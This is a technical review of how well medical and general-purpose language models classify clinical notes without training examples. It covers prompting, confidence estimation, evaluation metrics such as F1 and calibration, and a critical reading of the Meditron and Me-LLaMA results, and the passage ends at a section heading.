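# Zero-shot classification of clinical text by medical and general-purpose language models: accuracy, error patterns and safe use

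## Classifying clinical text without training examples

Clinical text classification sorts health care documents, such as progress notes, discharge summaries, radiology reports and patients' messages, into predefined categories. Its uses include diagnosis coding, matching patients to clinical trials and finding people at risk of a disease. Until recently, it nearly always began with clinicians reading a large set of texts and labelling each one with the right category. A program then learned from these labelled examples.

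A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can classify a clinical note using a question written in ordinary language. The hospital attaches the note to the question and takes the model's reply as the category. This is called zero-shot classification if the instructions contain no labelled examples and nobody has trained the model on the task. It saves clinicians' time because they do not have to label a new set of notes for each question. But a hospital with no labelled notes has nothing to check the replies against.

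Most language models are general-purpose, meaning that they are trained on broad text and not specially adapted to medicine. Developers have built medical-domain models, such as Meditron and Me-LLaMA, by further training general-purpose models on medical text, medical instructions or both. Whether this makes them better classifiers depends partly on how "better" is defined, because two models with the same accuracy can misclassify text about different patients.

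*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviews 65 studies published between 2020 and the third quarter of 2024. The studies most often used clinical notes, and the most frequent application was clinical decision support (29 papers). Typical tasks were extracting twelve treatment-related features from breast cancer pathology reports, deciding whether an epilepsy patient had been seizure-free since the last visit, and sorting patients' messages into categories such as symptoms, prescriptions and logistics.

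### What the notes look like

Clinical notes are long, and much of their text is copied or comes from templates. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, traced the sources of the text in 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. Notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, had a median length of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages. Half of that text was copied from elsewhere in the record, 34% came from templates, and the residents typed or dictated only 16%. The pattern extends beyond intensive care. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation.

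Copying text from earlier notes carries outdated facts into new ones. A reviewer on Grattan's team compared the copied text in 173 resident notes with laboratory results, medication records and orders, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note reported that a blood oxygen measure had improved and that clinicians were stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. By then the measure had fallen again and they had restarted the drug. A classifier that relies on such a note will be wrong about the patient's current state even if it interprets every sentence correctly.

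Abbreviations are another obstacle. *Diagnosis decoded* (Frings, Rust and colleagues, 2025), a study of 436 German discharge summaries, cites earlier research in which obscure, ambiguous or incorrect abbreviations confused primary care physicians. Many abbreviations have more than one meaning. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, a review, gives the example of "MS", which can stand for morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis or mass spectrometry.

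Negation is another difficulty. Doctors write down what they have ruled out, so the name of a disease often appears in the notes of people who do not have it. In a set of 40 medical documents that *Negated bio-events* describes, "no", "denies", "not" and "without" accounted for almost 93% of negations, but a program must still work out which words these terms apply to. A simple keyword search would raise an alert on "No evidence of aortic dissection", an example from *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, and clinicians who see many false alerts learn to ignore them.

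The following invented note has all of these features except length:

> 68F, T2DM, HTN, no hx of MI. Seen 3 d ago for cough, denies CP. Metformin stopped at that visit (AKI). Pt phoned 09:40: chest tightness since waking, L arm numb. Plan: cont. metformin, f/u 2 wk.

Written out, the note describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure who has never had a heart attack (myocardial infarction, MI). Three days ago she came in with a cough and reported no chest pain, and the doctor stopped her diabetes drug, metformin, because of an acute kidney injury. This morning she phoned with chest tightness and a numb left arm. The plan is to continue metformin and see her in two weeks.

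A hospital might put three questions to a model about this note:

- **Does the note record diabetes?** Yes, and the answer turns on one abbreviation. The same question about a heart attack has the answer no, although "MI" appears in the text.
- **Does the note contain an error?** Yes. The plan continues a drug that the doctor has stopped, probably because someone copied the line from an older note. Finding this means comparing two sentences that are each unremarkable alone.
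- **Is the message urgent?** Yes, because the new symptoms may be those of a heart attack. The older "denies CP" and the two-week follow-up both point the wrong way.

### From a prompt to a label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and selects the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The user applies this general process to classification by writing a prompt that contains the note, the question and the permitted answers, known as label words.

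Guo and Sarker (2025) tested prompts of this kind on five open models in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models on Healthcare Text Classification Tasks*, using four sets of social media posts and two sets of clinical notes. One prompt presents a note, asks whether it discusses a change of medication, and requires the reply to contain either "the presence of a medication change is discussed" or the same phrase with "not". The researchers reserved 80% of each dataset for adjusting the wording and stopped once fewer than ten answers were invalid. A prompt can therefore be called zero-shot because it contains no examples, even if someone used local data to refine its wording.

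The simplest way to get the label is to let the model write freely and search its reply for the label words. This occasionally fails because a model may add formatting or use different wording. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven open models on five collections of general English text with between 3 and 151 labels. In the Gemma 4 family, unusable replies fell from 0.22% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest.

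The other way is to block every token that does not belong to a permitted label, so the model can only give a valid answer. In Cook and Song's tests, this barely changed average accuracy, which was 72.4% with free output and 72.3% with restricted output. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports the same for sorting reviews into positive and negative, where three of four models scored identically under both methods and the fourth differed by 0.2 points.

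The choice of label words matters more. When Cook and Song replaced the labels with single letters, average accuracy dropped to about 67% in the plain-text format. In the *Constrained Decoding* experiment, models scored 6 to 9 points lower when they were barred from using the words "Positive" and "Negative" and had to express the answer another way. Neither experiment used clinical text, but there is no obvious reason why the choice between labels such as "urgent" and "A" should matter less in a hospital.

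Two related methods do use labelled examples of the task. Few-shot prompting includes solved cases in the prompt, typically one to five, and leaves the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those parameters by training on labelled cases. A model with general medical training can still be used zero-shot. Me-LLaMA, for example, is a zero-shot classifier on any task whose labelled cases were not used in its training. This is hard to verify for public datasets because, as Cook and Song point out, the training data of open models is not publicly documented.

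### Where the probability comes from

A hospital often wants a probability along with the label. It can then flag every note above a chosen level, the decision threshold, or pass the doubtful notes to a person. The most direct source is the scores that the model computes at the moment of answering. Writing s(yes) and s(no) for the scores of the two label tokens, the usual formula is

P(yes) = exp(s(yes)) / [exp(s(yes)) + exp(s(no))]

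This calculation leaves out all other tokens, which can distort the result. Suppose that, over the whole vocabulary, "yes" has a probability of 30%, "no" has 2%, "possibly" has 50%, and other tokens share the rest. Restricted to the two labels, P(yes) becomes 0.30/0.32, or 94%, which looks close to certain even though half of the original probability was on "possibly". Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this renormalisation bias. To correct it, they give each label a share of the probability of tokens with similar meanings before rescaling.

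Some labels, such as "not urgent", are several tokens long. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to give long labels lower scores, so some methods correct for length.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, instructed nine models to choose the letter of the correct answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks, calls a number obtained this way the verbalized probability and the one from the token scores the implicit probability. The two can differ, because the stated number is generated text like any other and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the scores behind the answer.

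Stated confidence works with any model, whereas some commercial services do not disclose token scores. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for that reason in 2024. For such services, one can also ask the same question several times with some randomness in the output and use the share of replies that agree with the majority as the confidence estimate. With ten repetitions, this estimate can only change in steps of 10%.

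### Counting the errors

The standard measures of a yes-or-no classifier all come from a table of four counts. Suppose a model has answered the diabetes question for 1,000 notes, and clinicians have established the right answers:

| | Diabetes recorded | Diabetes not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
| Model answers no | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
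| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of notes that are true cases: 200/1,000 = 20%.
- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds: 160/200 = 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears: 720/800 = 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged notes that are true cases: 160/240 = 67%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity: 85%.
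- **F1** combines precision and sensitivity in a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), and here comes to 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 88%, but a program that answered "no" to every note would reach 80%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 notes recorded diabetes, it would correctly flag 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 others. Its precision would fall from 67% to 14%.

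F1 is one of the most popular measures in this field, but it is easy to misread. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. Correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and a measure should either describe purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. It ignores true negatives, and swapping the positive and negative labels changes its value. In the table above, F1 is 0.73 for "diabetes recorded" and 0.92 for "diabetes not recorded", computed from the same answers.

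A program that reads nothing shows the problem most plainly. Take 100 notes, half of them true cases, and answer "yes" every time. Sensitivity is 100% and precision is 50%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 2/3

On balanced data, a classifier that answers "yes" every time has an F1 of 0.67. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, which is chance level. Answering "no" every time also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, but an F1 of zero. An F1 of 0.67 on balanced data may therefore come from a moderately useful classifier or from one that does no better than chance.

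More generally, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence, which is a useful baseline for published results. One of Guo and Sarker's tasks was to detect stigmatising language in clinical notes. Since 44% of the notes were positive, always answering "yes" would score about 0.61. Of the five models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.61, Llama 4 scored 0.59 and Gemma 3 scored 0.55. The test set had only about 200 notes and the margins of error are wide, but these F1 scores alone don't show that any of the three models was better than always answering "yes".

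The separate figures for precision and recall are much more informative. Gemma 3 found 97% of the notes that discussed a medication change, but only a third of its flags were correct. On stigmatising language, the same model found just 48% of the cases, with a precision of 64%. Its errors were mostly false alarms in the first task and mostly missed cases in the second, so it can't be described as generally "cautious" or "sensitive". Balanced accuracy is also limited here because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, although a missed case and a false alarm seldom harm a patient equally.

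### Whether the probabilities mean what they say

The measures so far count an answer as right or wrong, regardless of how confident the model was. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. Of the notes to which a well-calibrated model gives an 80% probability of diabetes, about 80% record diabetes. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which studies few-shot prompting, describes modern language models as overconfident, in that substantially fewer than 90% of the predictions they make with more than 90% confidence may be correct.

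Confidence in this sense is the probability of whichever label the model chose, so a note with a 10% probability of "yes" counts as a "no" with 90% confidence. The most common summary measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

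Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 notes. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90% and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60% and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

On average, confidence and accuracy are nine percentage points apart, and the whole of the gap comes from the answers that looked safest.

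ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If 33 of the 40 less confident answers in the example were right, the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and ECE would be 0.18. But if all 100 notes were then pooled into one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, and ECE would be zero. Studies usually fix the groups in advance, as *MedJev* (2026) does with 15 bands of equal width, but ECE values from different papers are comparable only if their groupings are. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot, which compares predicted probability with observed frequency over the whole range.

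A model can rank patients well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then seem safe enough to forgo major surgery. Less drastic miscalibration occurs in practice. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, five models had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one clearly overestimated the risk in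 part of the range and another underestimated it.

A model that is right 72% of the time and always reports 72% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence scores don't help identify which answers need checking.

Cook and Song's comparison shows both properties at once. In their study, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The figures are averages over nine of the models and all five datasets:

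| How Cook and Song obtained the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores, output restricted to the labels | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Second question: is this answer true? (token scores) | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Stated as a percentage, after the label | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Stated on a five-step verbal scale, after the label | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Agreement among ten repeated answers | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The five-step scale, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", was the best calibrated on average but among the worse at ranking. Token scores ranked better but were less well calibrated. Individual results could differ considerably from these averages. Qwen 3.5 9B, with restricted output and a correction for label length, had an ECE of only 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.79.

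On medical material, too, token scores rank answers better than stated confidence does. Bentegeac and colleagues gave their nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70. Token probabilities did better in every model, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.87. These figures come from 2024 models answering exam questions, so they do not apply directly to current models classifying notes. *TRIAGE* cites a comparison on five medical datasets in which token scores also did better, with the widest gaps in small models and where one class was rare.

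Token scores still need checking for overconfidence. Badhe and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that sorted online comments by emotion. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.57 with the usual rescaling, and 0.07 when tokens of similar meaning counted towards each label. They tried only two small models, neither on clinical text, but the difference is large enough to show that poorly calibrated probabilities can come from how the answer is read out as well as from the model.

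Systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, an article on predictive algorithms, found that medical research has paid much less attention to calibration than to ranking. Work on text classification shows the same pattern. Sakai and Lam write that all 65 studies in their review used accuracy-type measures, in which they include accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, precision, recall and area under the curve. Their detailed account gives two exceptions, one paper that reported class balance and one that gave only tables of counts like the one above. Nine papers also compared computing times. Sakai and Lam do not list calibration among the measures used.

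## How Meditron and Me-LLaMA were built and what their developers reported

Meditron and Me-LLaMA both started as Llama 2, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2023. All three are long out of date, but the two medical models still matter because their developers described the training in detail and compared the results with Llama 2, so readers can partly trace what the medical training changed. Model names include the model's size, so Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion parameters.

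### Continued pretraining and instruction tuning

Continued pretraining takes a finished model and carries on with its original exercise, predicting the next token, on text from one field. For a text with the tokens x_1 to x_n, it adjusts the model's parameters Θ to increase

L(Θ) = sum over i of log P_Θ(x_(i+1) | x_1, ..., x_i)

This sum grows as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the text, so nobody has to label the text. If articles often mention metformin together with type 2 diabetes, the model gets better at predicting one from the other, and a classifier can use that link when a note lists the drug but not the disease.

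Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of a request x and a good response y to increase log P_Θ(y | x). It teaches the form of an answer as well as its content. Without it, a model that receives a note and a question may write a second question or continue the note, because text often continues that way. This is a particular problem in zero-shot classification because the prompt contains no example answers for the model to imitate.

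Continued pretraining takes far more computing time than instruction tuning. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) report about 700 hours on 160 graphics processors for one pass of continued pretraining of their 70B model. One pass of instruction tuning took about 70 hours on eight processors, or about 1/200 of the computing time. For instruction tuning they used LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the existing parameters and training a small number of added ones.

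Both methods can damage a model's general skills. A model stores all its skills in the same parameters, so training on medical articles may overwrite what it learned from other text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A classifier needs general skills such as working out what "no" refers to and keeping to the two permitted answers. The usual precaution is replay, which means mixing some general text into the medical material.

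### The two recipes

| | Meditron (2023) | Me-LLaMA (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2, 7B and 70B | Llama 2, 13B and 70B |
| Continued pretraining | 48.1 billion tokens | 129 billion tokens |
| of which research papers and abstracts | 99% | 75% |
| of which clinical guidelines | 0.2% | none listed |
| of which clinical notes | none | 5% |
| of which general text | 1% | 20% |
| General instruction tuning | none | 214,595 examples |

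Meditron comes from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. For its training data, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023, *MEDITRON-70B*) collected about 5 million full articles and 16 million abstracts from PubMed, and 46,469 clinical guidelines from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization. Research articles explain diseases and treatments in complete, edited sentences. A model can learn from them what a drug is for, but they contain little clinical shorthand such as "68F, T2DM, no hx of MI". Guidelines connect symptoms with actions, which should help a model classify messages by urgency, but they made up only 107 million of the training tokens.

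Before settling on this mixture, the team tried several others on the 7B model, fine-tuned each version on exam questions and compared average scores. Llama 2 without medical pretraining scored 53.5%. Pretraining on full articles alone raised the score to 54.6%, and adding 1% of general text raised it to 56.2%. Adding 10 billion tokens of computer code, which some researchers had hoped would improve reasoning, lowered it to 49.0%. The final mixture, with abstracts and guidelines, reached 58.9%. Nearly all of the gain from 56.2% to 58.9% came from PubMedQA, a test with questions about PubMed abstracts. The score on the medical part of MMLU, a general exam collection, fell by about two points.

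Me-LLaMA, from Yale University, the University of Florida and the University of Texas, was trained partly on de-identified clinical notes and reports from MIMIC, a group of public hospital datasets. Meditron's training data lacked such notes, which contain the abbreviations, negations and half-sentences that a hospital classifier has to deal with. They make up one twentieth of Me-LLaMA's training data, or roughly 6.5 billion tokens, though the amount of distinct text is probably smaller because so much of a clinical record is copied.

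The instructions included 52,000 medical instructions from an existing collection, 34,000 medical flash cards, 20,000 exchanges between patients and online doctors, and 20,000 general conversations. Another 30,000 used MIMIC records and covered question answering, summarisation, classification and predicting death. These last examples are the closest to a hospital's questions. Much of the rest may make the model harder to use when the answer should be one word, because conversations can teach it to explain itself at length.

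Both model families were limited in how much text they could process at once. Meditron 7B was trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, and Meditron 70B and Me-LLaMA on passages of at most 4,096. At roughly four characters per token, the median resident's note in Grattan's study is about 2,700 tokens long. That would be too long for Meditron 7B, and the other models would have room for only one such note at a time.

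### Whether the models forgot

In a May 2024 version of their paper, Xie and colleagues tested forgetting with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, most of them unrelated to medicine. Meditron 70B scored 1.4 percentage points lower than its base model, Llama 2 70B, and Meditron 7B scored 1.2 points lower than its own. Me-LLaMA improved on its base models by 2.0 points at 70B and 1.0 at 13B. The team attributes the difference to general text, which made up 20% of Me-LLaMA's training data and 1% of Meditron's.

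That explanation is plausible, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A high rate makes forgetting more likely, and for the 70B models Meditron's was about nineteen times higher than Me-LLaMA's. PMC-LLaMA 13B, the third model in the comparison, trained on 5% general text and lost 3.0 points, more than Meditron lost with 1%. The 3.0-point figure is doubtful, however, because Xie and colleagues measured the loss against Llama 2, while their overview of medical models lists the first Llama as PMC-LLaMA's base.

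MMLU is also an exam, so it can't show whether a model still follows instructions. Chat tests measure this more directly. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies in conversation out of ten. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 8.10. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model of the same size and family, scored 4.38, although it did better on medical exams. Medical training can evidently improve exam answers while weakening instruction following, though the cause may be how OpenBioLLM's developers carried out the training.

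### Meditron's exam results

Hernández Cano and colleagues tested Meditron on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The MedQA questions are modeled on the United States medical licensing exam, the MedMCQA questions come from Indian entrance exams, and the third set is the medical part of MMLU. In the fourth set, PubMedQA, each question comes with a research abstract and is answered yes, no or maybe.

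The comparison with the base model, Llama 2, was fair because both models received the same instructions and the same number of solved examples (three for the 7B models and five for the 70B models). Llama 2 70B averaged 60.8% accuracy and Meditron 70B averaged 63.3%. After both were fine-tuned on exam questions, Llama 2 averaged 67.2% and Meditron 69.0%. When the fine-tuned models reasoned step by step five times and took a majority vote, the gap widened slightly, with Llama 2 at 69.2% and Meditron at 72.0%.

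More than half of the gain with solved examples came from PubMedQA. Meditron 70B improved by 7.0 points on PubMedQA, by 3.0 on MedQA with five options, and by less than 1.5 on each of the other tests. At 7B, the average rose by 4.2 points, almost entirely because of a 20-point gain on PubMedQA. The 7B base model scored 49% on that test, with a reported spread of 51 points either way depending on the choice of examples.

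PubMedQA is the most like classification of the four tests, since the model reads a text and picks one of three labels. Meditron's gain on it is the paper's best evidence that medical pretraining could help a classifier. But Meditron had trained on millions of abstracts of the same kind, which may have included some of the test abstracts, because PubMedQA dates from 2019 and the team collected articles up to August 2023. The gain may therefore not carry over to clinical notes, which were not in its training data.

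Meditron's developers open their paper by warning against using the model in medical applications without adapting it to the particular use and testing it further, including in randomised controlled trials.

### Me-LLaMA's twelve datasets

Xie and colleagues criticised earlier work for concentrating on exam questions and assembled a broader test. It has twelve datasets for six kinds of task:

- **Question answering:** PubMedQA, MedQA, MedMCQA and EmrQA, which asks about patient records.
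- **Finding medical terms in text:** the 2010 i2b2 dataset.
- **Extracting relations:** DDI, on interactions between drugs.
- **Classification:** HoC and MTSamples.
- **Summarisation:** PubMed articles and MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-ray reports.
- **Natural language inference:** BioNLI and MedNLI. Here the model judges how two passages relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it.

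HoC (Hallmarks of Cancer) consists of scientific text. The model has to name the biological features of cancer that a passage discusses, and several can apply. MTSamples contains transcribed medical reports, which the model sorts by specialty. Both use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Macro-F1 | Llama 2 70B | Meditron 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
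|---|---|---|---|
| HoC, zero-shot | 0.309 | 0.258 | 0.544 |
| MTSamples, zero-shot | 0.254 | 0.142 | 0.384 |
| HoC, fine-tuned | 0.818 | 0.702 | 0.841 |
| MTSamples, fine-tuned | 0.458 | 0.284 | 0.544 |

For the zero-shot rows, the team used the instruction-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Me-LLaMA. Me-LLaMA's lead is large in those rows, and its 70B chat model beat Llama 2's on eleven of the twelve datasets. Fine-tuning on labelled examples shrinks the lead on HoC from 0.235 to 0.023, so the examples evidently gave Llama 2 most of what it had lacked there.

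The results at 13B were closer. Me-LLaMA scored 0.335 on HoC and 0.229 on MTSamples without examples, against 0.228 and 0.133 for Llama 2's chat model. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored slightly higher on HoC, at 0.696 against 0.684 for Me-LLaMA. The team also compared Me-LLaMA's 13B chat model with three other medical models, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare.

The study compared Me-LLaMA with the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight of its twelve datasets, because privacy rules kept the team from sending patient data to the commercial models. With no examples, Me-LLaMA beat ChatGPT on five of the eight, though not on HoC or MTSamples, and GPT-4 beat Me-LLaMA on seven. The paper's most prominent claim, that Me-LLaMA surpasses GPT-4 on five of eight datasets, is based on comparing Me-LLaMA fine-tuned for each task with GPT-4 given no examples.

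In the May 2024 version of their paper, Xie and colleagues list the best earlier results from smaller models trained on the task as 0.864 on HoC and 0.650 on MTSamples. The fine-tuned Me-LLaMA 70B scored below both.

### Where Me-LLaMA's gains came from

Xie and colleagues also ran the 70B model without examples at each stage of its training:

| Zero-shot macro-F1, 70B | Llama 2 base model | After continued pretraining | After instruction tuning as well |
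|---|---|---|---|
| HoC | 0.255 | 0.252 | 0.544 |
| MTSamples | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.384 |
| MedNLI | 0.265 | 0.256 | 0.675 |

Continued pretraining on 129 billion tokens barely changed the scores on HoC and MedNLI, where the whole gain appeared after instruction tuning. On MTSamples, both steps improved the score. A model without instruction tuning may fail to output the right category even if it has learned to identify it, in which case the middle column understates what it learned.

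Llama 2 13B scored zero on MedQA, a five-option test on which blind guessing would get about 20%. When the team read the replies, they found that the automatic scoring had missed the model's true performance because the model did not keep to the requested format. Even the instruction-tuned Me-LLaMA 13B answered HoC questions with whole sentences, or wrote "Avoid immune destruction" where the label was "avoiding immune destruction". Its MedNLI answers included invisible characters and stray numbers.

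These scores therefore partly measure whether the model writes the label correctly. A hospital could prevent many invalid labels by restricting the output to the permitted ones. Doing so made little difference for Cook and Song's newer models, but it might have raised the scores of the base model, Llama 2, considerably and narrowed Me-LLaMA's lead.

Isolating the effect of continued pretraining would require comparing Me-LLaMA with a Llama 2 model given the same 214,595 instructions but no medical pretraining, and the published tables do not include one. The closest substitute is AlpaCare 13B, which Xie and colleagues describe as Llama 2 13B with medical instruction tuning only. Its 52,000 instructions are also part of Me-LLaMA's set, so Me-LLaMA had about 160,000 more instructions as well as the pretraining. Me-LLaMA scored higher than AlpaCare on HoC (0.335 to 0.267) and lower on MTSamples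 (0.229 to 0.273). Two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no clear sign that continued pretraining made Me-LLaMA a better zero-shot classifier.

### Why a hospital cannot rely on these scores

Exam questions test a different skill from note classification. The writer of an exam question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most of the others and makes sure that one option is right. Clinical notes are not prepared this way, and knowing the best treatment for diabetes is of little use for spotting a single abbreviation in a note. Me-LLaMA's two classification datasets are closer to note classification, but neither involves deciding whether a condition is present, a note contains an error or a patient needs help quickly.

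The fine-tuned scores show how well a medical model learns a task from labelled data, such as the 1,108 labelled texts the models trained on for HoC. These scores apply to hospitals that have such data, but a hospital that wants zero-shot classification has chosen not to do that labelling.

The zero-shot comparisons are uneven because Meditron 70B, which had no instruction tuning, was compared with chat models that did. Its score of 0.000 on EmrQA reflects the format of its answers more than its medical knowledge. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that Meditron followed instructions poorly and ran a second comparison, in which most prompts contained five solved examples. Me-LLaMA also scored higher on eleven of twelve datasets in that comparison, but those are few-shot results. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Me-LLaMA differ in both pretraining and instruction tuning, so the gap between them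 can't be credited to either alone. Independent comparisons with base models have since been less favourable to medical training.

Neither team reported calibration, or sensitivity and specificity for yes-or-no questions about clinical notes, so their results can't show which patients a classifier would miss or whether a hospital could trust its probabilities.

### Later models from the same developers and others

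Newer medical models start from stronger general-purpose ones, and several of their developers have dropped continued pretraining on medical text.

| Model | Base model | Added training material |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical (2024) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, later Llama 3.1 8B | 410,000 medical and 190,000 general instructions, and ranked answers |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Guidelines, articles, synthetic diagnostic conversations, exam questions, general text |
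| MedGemma 27B, text version (2025) | Gemma 3 27B | About 199,000 medical questions from existing sets and 200,000 synthetic ones |
| MeditronFO (2026) | Five models, including Apertus 70B | Eight medical question sets and three synthetic additions |

UltraMedical, from Tsinghua University and partners, uses only instruction tuning followed by preference learning. Preference learning trains the model on a better and a worse answer to the same question, so that the better one becomes more probable. GPT-4 wrote most of the example answers and ranked the competing ones. About half of the medical instructions are exam questions.

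On an average of nine medical question sets, the best single 8B version of UltraMedical scored 77.5%, against 68.6% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. At 70B the gain was smaller, from 82.7% to 85.8%, and the score on the whole of MMLU fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. Tsinghua C3I Lab's description of the later version, *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical*, gives a medical average of 76.8%, against 71.4% for Meta's model, with no loss on MMLU. Instruction tuning can evidently produce large exam gains without medical pretraining, which makes it harder to attribute Me-LLaMA's gains to its pretraining.

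The EPFL group again used continued pretraining for its next model, with a wider range of material. EPFLiGHT's *Meditron3-8B*, the developers' description of the smaller version, lists synthetic conversations about possible diagnoses and exam questions enriched by a language model, along with guidelines, articles and general text. It also states that the model has had no instruction tuning and is for research only, so it was not built for zero-shot classification. The group tested the series on multiple-choice questions but acknowledged the limits of such tests, writing that "Medicine is not multiple choice". Results for the 8B version were not yet available when the group wrote the description.

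Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a 27B text model whose medical training took place entirely after pretraining. The developers trained MedGemma to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions and the probabilities behind them, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. MedGemma's reported score on MedQA is 87.7%, against 74.9% for its base model, Gemma 3 27B. The conditions may not have been equal, because the table marks only MedGemma's score as using extra computation when answering. On MMLU Pro, a harder general exam, MedGemma scored 60.2% and the base model 67.5%. The report calls such decreases minor, but this one is about seven points, more than Meditron lost on MMLU.

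Google's team suggests using MedGemma to extract information from clinical notes, such as to match patients with trials. But the team's zero-shot classification tests used images. In the closest text experiment, models answered questions about artificial patient records, with 19 records in the test set. MedGemma answered 86.3% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 answered 84.2%. The records had structured entries but no clinical notes, which the team names as a key limitation.

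EPFL's most recent series is MeditronFO ("fully open"). In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) combined eight sets of medical questions with synthetic material based on clinical guidelines, exam-style questions and short patient cases. Four physicians checked the data. The researchers applied the same training to five base models. According to EPFL (2026), every model outperformed its base, and the strongest, built on the open model Apertus 70B, gained 6.6 percentage points on medical exams.

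These are again mainly results on medical questions. The team released MeditronFO's medical training data along with the model, so a researcher who wants to test it as a classifier can search the data for the test texts before treating a score as zero-shot.

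## Ten medical models compared with the models they were built from

Meditron's developers gave the model and its base, Llama 2, the same instructions and solved examples. But a shared prompt can suit one model better than the other, and a lead of two or three points can arise by chance. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems when it compared seven medical language models with their base models on exam-style questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten models and added tasks that use real clinical notes.

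The ten medical models are two sizes of Meditron, two of OpenBioLLM, three versions of Med42, and one each of Clinical-Camel, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM. Most were trained on PubMed articles, medical question sets or both. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed their training data.

### A separate prompt for each model

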